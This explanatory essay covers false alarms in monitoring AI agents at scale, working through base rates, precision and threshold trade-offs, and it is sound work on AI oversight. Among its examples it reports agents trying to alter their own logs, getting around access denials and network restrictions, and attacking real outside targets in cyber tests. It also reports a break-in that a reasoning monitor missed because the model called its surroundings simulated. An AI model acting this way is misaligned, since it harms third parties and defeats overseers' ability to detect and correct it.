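# False alarms when monitoring billions of AI agents

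## How AI agents are monitored and what counts as a false alarm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Companies that run many agents also use monitors, which are automated systems that read what the agents do and score how suspicious it looks. A monitor flags behaviour that scores high enough, and someone may then have to find out whether the agent did anything wrong. A flag on innocent behaviour is a false alarm, or false positive. Agents already take billions of actions and seem to misbehave rarely, so a monitor that wrongly flags only one innocent action in a thousand can raise more false alarms than any staff could investigate. The few flags on real misconduct are mixed in with them.

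### What an agent does and what a monitor reads

An action is a step that a monitor can judge separately, and a trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions, together with the reasoning the agent wrote down between them. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a test that fails whenever a date falls in February. The agent lists the project's files, opens the test and runs it. It edits one line of the date function and runs the test again, but the test now fails because it has no database connection. The agent then searches the project for connection settings, opens a configuration file that contains a password, and uses the password to connect to a database. It reruns the test, which passes, and reports back to the programmer. This task took ten actions.

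A chatbot could only have told the programmer where to find the password. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from industry, universities and civil society, argues that agents need monitoring because, unlike chatbots, they act directly through digital tools and so can cause incidents themselves. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

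At its simplest, a monitor reads a record of the agent's actions, such as the text of a command, the name of a file the agent opened, or the output that came back. Many monitors also read the agent's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", because a plan to do harm may appear there before the agent acts on it. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for this kind of monitoring. A developer with access to the model's inner workings can also train a small classifier on the numbers the network computes between input and output.

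A more detailed log gives a monitor more evidence but takes more storage and processing. A complete log would hold every call to the language model, every reasoning step, every use of a tool and every exchange with other agents. Srikumar and Nguyen consider that impractical for a company such as a bank with thousands of new clients a day. Logs can also be unreliable. Agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation, which Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, described to The Indian Express, found that about a fifth of the agents that took part had tried to alter the logs of what they did. If an agent can edit its own logs, it may remove anything suspicious before the monitor reads them.

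### From score to human decision

Suppose the monitor scores each of the coding agent's ten actions from 0 to 100 and raises a flag when a score reaches its threshold of 70. Opening the test file scores 3. Opening the configuration file that contains the password scores 78, because an agent trying to steal credentials would start the same way, so the monitor raises a flag. Further automated checks may then discard the flag. If they don't, it becomes an alert and waits for a human reviewer.

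The reviewer opens the trajectory and reads what the programmer asked for. If the password belongs to a practice database that the programmer set up for such tests, the flag was a false alarm. But the password may open the company's live customer records, which the agent should not have touched. The flagged action looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to check the context, which takes time and often some knowledge of the project. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar point about banks, where a reviewer needs expertise in the field as well as skill in sorting alerts to judge whether an agent treated a client defensibly or discriminated.

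METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described a basic monitor. According to The Indian Express, one AI system reviews each action that an agent proposes, and if an action looks harmful, it pauses the evaluation and sends the action to a human. METR also listed four ways this can fail. A harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, get past it undetected, or be flagged and then wrongly cleared by the reviewer. Because reviewers can make this mistake, a company's count of "false alarms" is a count of the flags that reviewers dismissed, some of which may have been correct.

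### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

METR's monitor intervenes before the agent acts. Other monitors read the record after the action has taken effect and send suspicious cases for review.

A blocking monitor has to decide quickly, usually from what the agent has done so far, and each of its false alarms interrupts legitimate work. If a human must approve the action, the agent waits until they do. A monitor for later review can read the whole trajectory and compare it with others, and its false alarms take up reviewers' time without stopping any agent, but it can't undo harm already done. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, as Srikumar and Nguyen recount. Partnership on AI therefore ties the need for real-time detection to the stakes of an action and whether anyone can reverse it. It treats payments,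 deleted records and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) as reversible.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses both arrangements on its own research and engineering agents and has published figures for them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an online monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before execution, usually within seconds. In August 2026 that monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month and about 700 a day. A separate offline monitor reads the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. In this report, the 100,000 are flags and the 50 are alerts.

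Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the offline monitor's rate as one to two cases per thousand, but doesn't specify a thousand of what. If the units are roughly comparable, the offline monitor flags about 50 to 90 times as often as the online monitor blocks. That would be a sensible setup, given the harm a wrongful block can do. Neither rate is a false-positive rate, because both count all flags or blocks, whether correct or not. The press accounts don't report how many of the blocked decisions were real misconduct.

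### The four possible outcomes

For any one action there are two facts to combine, whether it was harmful and whether the monitor flagged it. Take an invented batch of 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Innocent actions | 99 (false positives, or false alarms) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
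| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table, and each has its own denominator.

- The base rate is the share of all actions that really are misconduct: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real misconduct that the monitor flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent actions that the monitor flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
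- Precision is the share of flags that are real misconduct: 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision. More than half of the flags in this batch are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%, because that rate is the share of innocent actions that get flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the flags are what reviewers have to check. Precision also depends on how common misconduct is, since the same monitor would still raise about 100 false alarms in a batch of 10,000 actions with only one harmful action.

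A company can change these numbers by moving the threshold, but it cannot improve them all that way. Every action that scores above 70 also scores above 50. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 therefore keeps all the old flags and adds new ones, some on harmful actions and some on innocent ones. In symbols, if *t* is the threshold,

sensitivity(*t*) = P(score ≥ *t* | harmful) and false-positive rate(*t*) = P(score ≥ *t* | innocent),

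where P(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases in which B holds. Neither probability can fall when *t* falls. Continuing the invented batch, with the scores spread in a plausible way:

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged (of 100) | Innocent actions flagged (of 9,900) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 0.1% | 88% |
| 70 | 90 | 99 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
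| 50 | 96 | 495 | 96% | 5% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches six more harmful actions but adds 396 false alarms, or 66 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is and whether anyone has time to review the extra flags. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. Only a monitor whose scores separate harmful from innocent actions more cleanly can catch more harmful actions and raise fewer false alarms at the same time.

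All of this assumes that each action is plainly harmful or plainly innocent, but agents' actions are often hard to classify. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents, whose task was to synthesise public data on medical spending, gained access to the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When one route was closed, the agent tried another. Arora told The Indian Express that the monitoring system should have treated a second attempt after a denial as a red flag. That seems right for the Medicare case, but the coding agent with the February bug also worked around an obstacle, and a programmer would mostly want it to. A monitor that flagged every workaround would catch the Medicare agent but also raise a great many false alarms on agents like the coding one. Arora thinks a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations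 never write down what an agent may do. Without a written boundary, two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a flag was false, so the false-positive rate has no definite value.

### How many agents there are to monitor

Companies count their agents in different ways. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at the same moment on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to the company's September announcement, which CNA reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, counts agents that are active on a given day. Its founder, Robin Li, announced in November 2026 that Baidu's internal count had risen from 5,000 to 37,000 within a year, according to DoNews' *李彦宏：百度内部每天的活跃智能体数一年内增至 3.7 万* (2026). Both figures are self-reported, and each covers only one company.

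Worldwide counts of AI agents are only estimates, and the prominent ones come from one market-research firm, IDC. The best-known forecast is 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Microsoft uses it widely, and a footnote in its *Agent Readiness Framework* attributes it to a May 2025 IDC publication that Microsoft sponsored. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), published that December, gave a slightly more cautious forecast of over 1 billion actively deployed agents by 2029, forty times the number in 2025, taking 217 billion actions a day. The count covers agents built into applications, standalone agents sold by software and service providers, agents that customers configure with little or no code, and agents custom-built for one enterprise. Perilli (2026), in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, repeated these figures for IDC and expected customer-configured and standalone agents to dominate by 2030. If so,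 many of the agents may belong to ordinary companies that have never built a monitor.

In the latest forecast, from July 2026, IDC counted 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and expected 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.216 billion in 2030, as 郑 (2026) reported in *从Token到DAA，百度重算Agent这笔账*. IDC counts "daily active agents", which Baidu (2026) explains as the number of agents "actively working and delivering results". If the number grew at a steady rate from 2026 to 2030, it would multiply by 2.3 every year. It would reach about 420 million in 2028, a third of the number in the forecast that Microsoft sponsored, and just under a billion in 2029.

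The forecasters have a commercial interest in large numbers. Microsoft sells Agent 365, software that tracks a customer's agents. Carrier Management (2025), which reported its launch alongside the 1.3 billion figure, noted that some customers had struggled to make agents work and that this was adding to fears of a market bubble. Baidu sells agents and proposed the daily-active measure. 钛媒体's *李彦宏首提以“日活智能体数”衡量智能经济* (2026) said that Baidu and IDC would jointly publish the white paper defining it. IDC sells research on the subject, and IDC (2026) announced new research programmes on agentic AI platforms along with its expectation that agent deployments would "reach the billions". A billion agents is therefore better treated as a scenario than as a prediction, though these interests don't make the forecasts wrong.

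Nobody monitors a billion agents today, so any account of monitoring at that scale is an extrapolation. Suppose 1 billion agents each take 100 actions in a day, and one action in 10 million is harmful. A monitor reads every action, catches 90% of the harmful ones, and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The total of 100 billion actions is less than half of IDC's daily figure for 2029 and about 3,000 times what Anthropic's online monitor analysed on an average day in August 2026. The rate of harm is an assumption. The false-positive rate is of the same order as the share of cases that Anthropic's offline monitor flags, and far above the share of decisions that its online monitor blocks. Under these assumptions, the monitor would raise about 100 million flags a day, or about 10 million if there were a tenth as many agents.

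A company has to work out how many flagged cases its fixed number of reviewers can investigate. A state faces the same question when it writes oversight into law, as the European Union did in its AI Act, which requires that humans can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Another AI system can do some of the reviewing, but it will also make errors, and someone still has to decide which of its verdicts to check.

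## Why most flags are false when misconduct is rare

In the example of a billion agents, the monitor raises roughly 100 million flags a day, and only about 9,000 of them are for real misconduct. There are ten million innocent actions for every harmful one, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent actions, so there are about 10,000 false alarms for every harmful action.

### The formula for precision

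Suppose a monitor reads *N* actions. Let *π* be the base rate, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Then *Nπ* of the actions are harmful and the monitor flags a share *s* of them, which makes *Nsπ* true flags. The remaining *N*(1 − *π*) actions are innocent, and the monitor flags a share *f* of those, which makes *Nf*(1 − *π*) false flags. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels because it appears in every term:

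precision = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given misconduct into the probability of misconduct given a flag.

In the worked example, 100 billion actions at a base rate of 1 in 10 million include 10,000 harmful ones. The monitor catches 9,000 of these and misses 1,000. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,990,000 innocent actions, or 99,999,990 of them. So 9,000 of its 100,008,990 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

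Precision doesn't depend on the number of agents, because *N* cancels. A company with 1,000 such agents would get about 100 flags a day from the same monitor, with a true one roughly every 110 days. Its staff could read every flag, but a billion agents would produce far more than anyone could read.

The odds that a randomly chosen action is harmful are about 1 to 10 million. The monitor is *s*/*f* = 900 times as likely to flag a harmful action as an innocent one, so a flag multiplies those odds by 900, to about 1 to 11,000. A flag is therefore strong evidence of misconduct, but a flagged action is still almost certainly innocent. The absence of a flag lowers the odds of harm only tenfold, to about 1 to 100 million, because the 1,000 harmful actions the monitor missed are among nearly 100 billion unflagged ones.

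### What false-positive rate a company would need

A company might instead start from the precision it wants and ask how low the false-positive rate would have to be. Calling the target precision *p* and solving the formula for *f* gives

*f* = *sπ*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *π*)).

For the worked example, with sensitivity fixed at 90%, the results are:

| Target precision | Highest false-positive rate allowed | False flags a day | All flags a day |
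|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 9 in 1 million | 891,000 | 900,000 |
| 10% | about 8 in 10 million | 81,000 | 90,000 |
| 50% | about 9 in 100 million | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The example's monitor has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, so it would have to improve about 11,000-fold to reach 50% precision, and about 1,200-fold to reach 10%. When misconduct is rare, 1 − *π* is very close to 1, and the requirement for 50% precision becomes simply *f* ≈ *sπ*. In other words, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate itself. (Whether anyone could test a monitor well enough to confirm such a rate is a separate problem.)

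Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. Its false-positive rate can't have been much above 2 in 100,000, because that is its rate for all blocks, right or wrong. In the worked example, a monitor with that false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity would have a precision of about 0.4%. That is nearly 50 times better than 0.009%, but more than 99 flags in 100 would still be false.

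Raising sensitivity improves precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate does. If the monitor caught all 10,000 harmful actions instead of 9,000, precision would rise from 0.009% to 0.010%. A monitor that already catches 90% of harmful actions can catch at most one-ninth more, whereas halving the false-positive rate doubles precision, and a company can in principle halve it many times. Raising sensitivity by lowering the threshold would probably reduce precision. The 1,000 missed actions may still be worth catching.

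### The base-rate fallacy

People who judge such cases by intuition tend to focus on how accurate the test is and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

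He studied intrusion detection software, which reads a computer system's logs and raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking in. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and about two dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

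Axelsson calculated that with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a perfect detection rate, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. (The 1999 paper prints this as "0.66%", which he corrected to 66% in the journal version.) Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% only reduces the share to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same as in the worked example, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this rate produces about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He expected the officer to stop caring about alarms long before that point, even though one person could in theory investigate them all.

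Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the false-alarm rate needed with the rates in published tests of real detectors. Several detectors, including all those he examined that look for unusual behaviour, had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At those rates, between about one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be correct. A few others came close to the requirement, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson doubted how far those results would carry over to real networks, partly because the harmless traffic in the DARPA test probably resembled the traffic the developers had used for training.

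The weak point of the argument is the base rate, which Axelsson called subjective and wanted others to measure. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data and intrusions probably wouldn't increase at the same rate. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to AI agents, because a misbehaving agent is one of the agents being monitored, while Axelsson's intruders are separate from the users who fill the logs. If a company doubles the number of its agents and they behave as before, misconduct doubles too and the base rate stays the same.

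In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisited Axelsson's argument and urged researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. That seems sensible when nearly all of a monitor's flags are false.

### Spies and polygraphs

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation about people. The US Department of Energy was using polygraph tests to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and credited the polygraph with more accuracy than it thought the research supported. It then compared a sensitive threshold with a strict one:

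| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail (of 9,990) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Under the strict threshold, an employee who fails is about ten times as likely to be a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The National Research Council concluded that the department faced an unacceptable choice between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. It noted that tests must be extremely accurate to screen for offences rarer than about 1 in 1,000. The base rate in the worked example is 10,000 times lower than that.

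The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would be right about 99.9% of them. Likewise, in the worked example, a monitor that never raised a flag would be wrong about only one action in 10 million. A high accuracy figure is therefore almost useless for judging a monitor for rare misconduct unless it comes with the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

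False alarms are easier to resolve when monitoring agents than when screening for spies with a polygraph, because a reviewer can usually open the flagged trajectory and see what the agent did. A false alarm therefore takes time to review but doesn't have to leave an innocent party under suspicion. The National Research Council found no better follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. Medicine only occasionally uses imperfect tests to screen for very rare conditions, and when it does, according to the Council, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or there is a better follow-up test for those who test positive.

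### How rare misconduct by agents really is

The worked example assumes that one action in 10 million is harmful. Half of its monitor's flags would be correct if the base rate were *π* = *f* / (*s* + *f*), or about 1 in 900. If misconduct were more common than that, most flags would be correct.

Some published rates of misconduct are far above 1 in 900. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 when some of the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). If 8% of all trajectories contained misconduct, and the example's sensitivity and false-positive rate held for whole trajectories, about 99% of flags would be correct.

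That 8% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed. The rate also depends on the mix of models. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent publicly posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI said that it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

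AISI then ran a larger set of tests to find out how common the behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers counted the runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% or less for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

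A simulation can make such rates too high or too low. An agent that realises its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which makes the measured rate too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that suspects a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less often, raised it far more. The researchers therefore couldn't say how much of the improvement was real. So neither the zero for Claude Opus 5.5 nor the 60% for Mythos 5 is a deployment rate.

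Rates from everyday work are lower. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, reports that when the company's own staff used the model, an automated offline monitor found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). Most were fairly mundane. For example, when the model lacked the credentials for a service such as GitHub, it sometimes searched for them among the resources it could reach. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in less than 0.0002% of completions, and only in earlier versions of the model. During training, where tasks can reward shortcuts, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

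The rate of misconduct can change enormously depending on which transcripts are counted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A fourth incident turned up in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. It found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, or about one in 69 million, and nothing else as severe. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because the second search added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from settings where a break-in was never likely.

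If a monitor like the one in the worked example judged each of these units, whether a completion, a training episode or a whole run, its precision would be as follows:

| Source and behaviour | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, break-ins, wide search | 7 in 481 million | 0.001% |
| Worked example (assumed) | 1 in 10 million | 0.009% |
| Anthropic, clear dishonesty in internal use | under 1 in 500,000 | under 0.2% |
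| Anthropic, break-ins, first search | 6 in 141,000 | 4% |
| Anthropic, getting around restrictions in internal use | under 1 in 10,000 | under 9% |
| Anthropic, getting around network restrictions in training | about 1 in 2,000 | 31% |
| AISI, unsanctioned actions in cyber tests | 10 in 122 | 99% |

These rates can't be compared directly, because a run with thousands of actions offers many more chances for misconduct, and for false alarms, than a single completion. Still, only the AISI tests have a base rate above 1 in 900. The internal-use figures are probably the best guide to deployment, because they come from people doing real work. By those figures, the assumed rate of 1 in 10 million could be too low by a factor of up to 20 for clear dishonesty, or up to 1,000 if every workaround counts, but most flags would be false in either case.

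These figures come from one company's monitoring of its own model, however, and they can't include misconduct that the monitor missed. Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the break-in as harmless. If such misconduct is common, the true base rate is higher than the published one, and the monitor's sensitivity is lower.

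A higher base rate would improve precision but give reviewers more flags to check. If one action in 10,000 in the worked example were harmful, the monitor would still raise nearly 100 million false flags a day, plus 9 million true ones, and precision would rise to about 8%.

### When mostly false flags are worth investigating

Low precision isn't a reason to ignore flags if a missed case would do enough damage. Suppose that investigating a flag costs *c*, and that investigating a true one averts harm worth *H*. If a share *p* of the flags are true, the average investigation averts *pH*, so it is worth doing when

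*pH* > *c*, or equivalently *H* > *c* / *p*.

In the worked example, *p* is about 1 in 11,000. If a review cost $10 (an invented figure), it would pay for itself if catching a harmful action prevented more than about $111,000 of harm. An agent that deletes a company's customer records could easily do that much damage, but an agent that reads a file it shouldn't have opened usually wouldn't. Reviewing all 100 million flags would cost about $1 billion a day and require finding enough reviewers.

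The rule applies to each group of flags separately, and an average can hide this. In the polygraph example, the strict threshold catches two spies in 41 investigations, or about 20 investigations per spy. The sensitive threshold catches six more spies but requires another 1,565 investigations, or about 260 per extra spy. The strict threshold is therefore the better choice if catching a spy is worth 100 investigations, and the sensitive one is better if it is worth 500.

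Both *c* and *H* are easy to get wrong. *c* includes a flag's effects on the innocent. The National Research Council expected that a polygraph sensitive enough to find most spies would implicate hundreds or even thousands of innocent employees for each spy it caught. It warned that this could damage morale and drive away people with scarce skills. An agent has no career to damage, but a false flag can still delay the person who set the task if the monitor blocks the agent's work until someone reviews the flag.

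*H* is only the harm that the review can still prevent. In the AISI tests, the agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour, but the review could avert only what the agents would have done next. One agent had already targeted an open-source project with malicious code, which stayed out of the project because a human maintainer refused to approve it.

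The rule also becomes less useful as the possible harm grows. In the worked example, about one unflagged action in 100 million is harmful, so if a missed case could cost more than $1 billion, a $10 review would be worthwhile even for unflagged actions. Reviewing all of them would cost about $1 trillion a day. Since nearly every review would be worth its cost, a company that takes harms of that size seriously has to choose the reviews that would prevent the most harm in the time its reviewers have.

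## Counting by action, by agent and by model

The 100 million false flags in the worked example are on individual actions, but when a company pauses an agent or has a reviewer open its trajectory, the decision applies to the whole agent. The number of agents that get a false flag depends on how many actions each one takes and on whether false flags occur at random or share a cause, as they often will when millions of agents run on the same model.

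### False flags per agent

An innocent agent gets through the day without a flag only if the monitor passes every one of its *n* actions. Suppose the monitor's errors are independent, so that a false flag on one action makes another neither more nor less likely. Then the probability of passing them all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and

P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a false-positive rate of *f* = 0.1% per action and *n* = 100 actions per agent a day, the monitor falsely flags 9.5% of agents, or about 95 million, at least once a day. This is slightly fewer than the 100 million flags because some agents get more than one. After 30 days, or 3,000 actions per agent, it has falsely flagged about 95% of agents at least once. When *nf* is small, the share of agents flagged each day is close to *nf*, so a company that wants to flag only 0.1% of innocent agents a day needs a false-positive rate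 of about 1 in 100,000 per action.

Counting agents instead of actions barely changes the precision. If the 10,000 harmful actions come from 10,000 different agents, the monitor flags about 9,100 of those agents along with 95 million innocent ones. About one flagged agent in 10,500 has done something harmful, compared with one flagged action in 11,000.

Companies may also run several detection rules at once, such as one for passwords and another for deleted files. If the rules' errors are independent, their combined false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…, with one factor for each rule. Ten rules at 0.1% each would wrongly flag about 1% of innocent actions and, at 100 actions per agent per day, 63% of innocent agents every day. Rules that tend to flag the same innocent actions add less to the combined rate, which can never exceed the sum of the separate rates. Statisticians call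 the chance of at least one false alarm in a set of tests the family-wise error rate. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) points out that this rate approaches 1 as the number of tests grows, so a monitor designed to keep it low over a long stream of data would detect very little.

Setting the threshold for whole trajectories avoids the formula. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) did this for software that scores each step of an agent's work to predict whether the task will fail. They counted a false alarm whenever the score crossed the threshold at any step of a task that would have succeeded. To set the threshold, they recorded the worst score in each successful trajectory. For example, if 5% of successful trajectories went above 0.8 at some step, a threshold of 0.8 would have a false-positive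 rate of about 5% per trajectory. This works even if the errors within a trajectory aren't independent. However, the method predicts task failure, and misconduct is much rarer.

A trajectory-level rate also depends heavily on what the monitor reads. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) had a language model judge trajectories from a simulated support desk, some with faults he had inserted. When the model read only the request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the clean runs, depending on which set of runs he compared. When he told it to check each step, it flagged none of 100 clean runs and still caught every fault of the four types that had left the reply unchanged. With 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval reaches 3.6%, which would be 36 million of a billion agents. Real trajectories may also be harder to judge. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm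 Auditing* (2026) reports that true and false alarms from agent safety monitors often had similar scores. When they do, raising the threshold would remove both.

### False flags that share a cause

The average number of false flags is *Nf* whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how the flags are spread over agents and days.

Within one trajectory, a false flag can cause others. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that predict when machines need maintenance. The monitor compares each new stretch of engine data with the history so far, and leaves any stretch it rejects out of that history. After one false rejection the history is out of date, so the monitor may reject the following stretches too. If false flags in the worked example came in runs of ten, the same 100 million flags would fall on about 10 million agents instead of 95 million. Widening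 the thresholds using data from whole trajectories brought *ConfGuard*'s false-alarm rate below its target of 5%. But in one test, on an operating pattern the monitor hadn't been calibrated on, the rate reached 6.1%.

Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. Suppose 1% of the billion agents, like the coding agent with the February bug, open a file containing a password once a day for a good reason. If the monitor flags this every time, this one harmless behavior produces 10 million false flags a day.

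Shared habits also make the daily total hard to predict. With independent errors, its standard deviation is √(*Nf*(1 − *f*)), or about 10,000 on a total of 100 million, which is almost no variation at all. If the errors on any two actions have a correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

√(*Nf*(1 − *f*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

A correlation of one in a million is far too small to notice in any pair of actions, but it raises the standard deviation to about 3.2 million.

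A model update can change the behaviour of every copy on the same day. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with its successor without changing the classifiers or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update had shifted the scores of harmless prompts so that more of them reached the fixed threshold. The classifiers still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so checking the ranking alone would have missed the problem.

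Most of the increases came from replacing a raw "base" model with a version trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than a routine update. In a second set of nine comparisons, mostly between models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two cases and stayed within a factor of two in six others. In the ninth, it fell to about a twentieth of its previous level, and the share of harmful prompts that the classifier caught fell from 74% to 37%. A sudden drop in flags after an update may therefore mean the monitor has stopped working properly.

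Shire and Kim could restore the intended rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without new labels. They tested single prompts, not agents, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. A fifteenfold rise in the worked example would mean 1.5 billion false flags a day until someone reset the threshold.

New tasks can raise the false-alarm rate, just as a new model can. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold raised no false alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the requests and the format of the source material changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

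### Settling flags by cause

If millions of flags come from one habit, a reviewer who understands the habit can settle them together. *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms* (Julisch, 2003) developed this approach for network security. Julisch's software grouped alarms with similar features, such as type, source, target and time, and described each group in a single line. A person then looked for each group's cause.

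One commercial site's log for April 2001 contained 156,380 alarms, and thirteen groups of alarms covered 95% of them. More than 108,000 of the alarms had the same harmless cause. The site's search engine wrote the dots in web addresses as "%2E", which matched the pattern of a known attack, so every click on a search result set off an alarm. Across 192 monthly logs from 16 detection systems, an average of 18 groups covered 90% of the alarms in a log. Julisch needed one to two hours to interpret the groups in each log he analysed.

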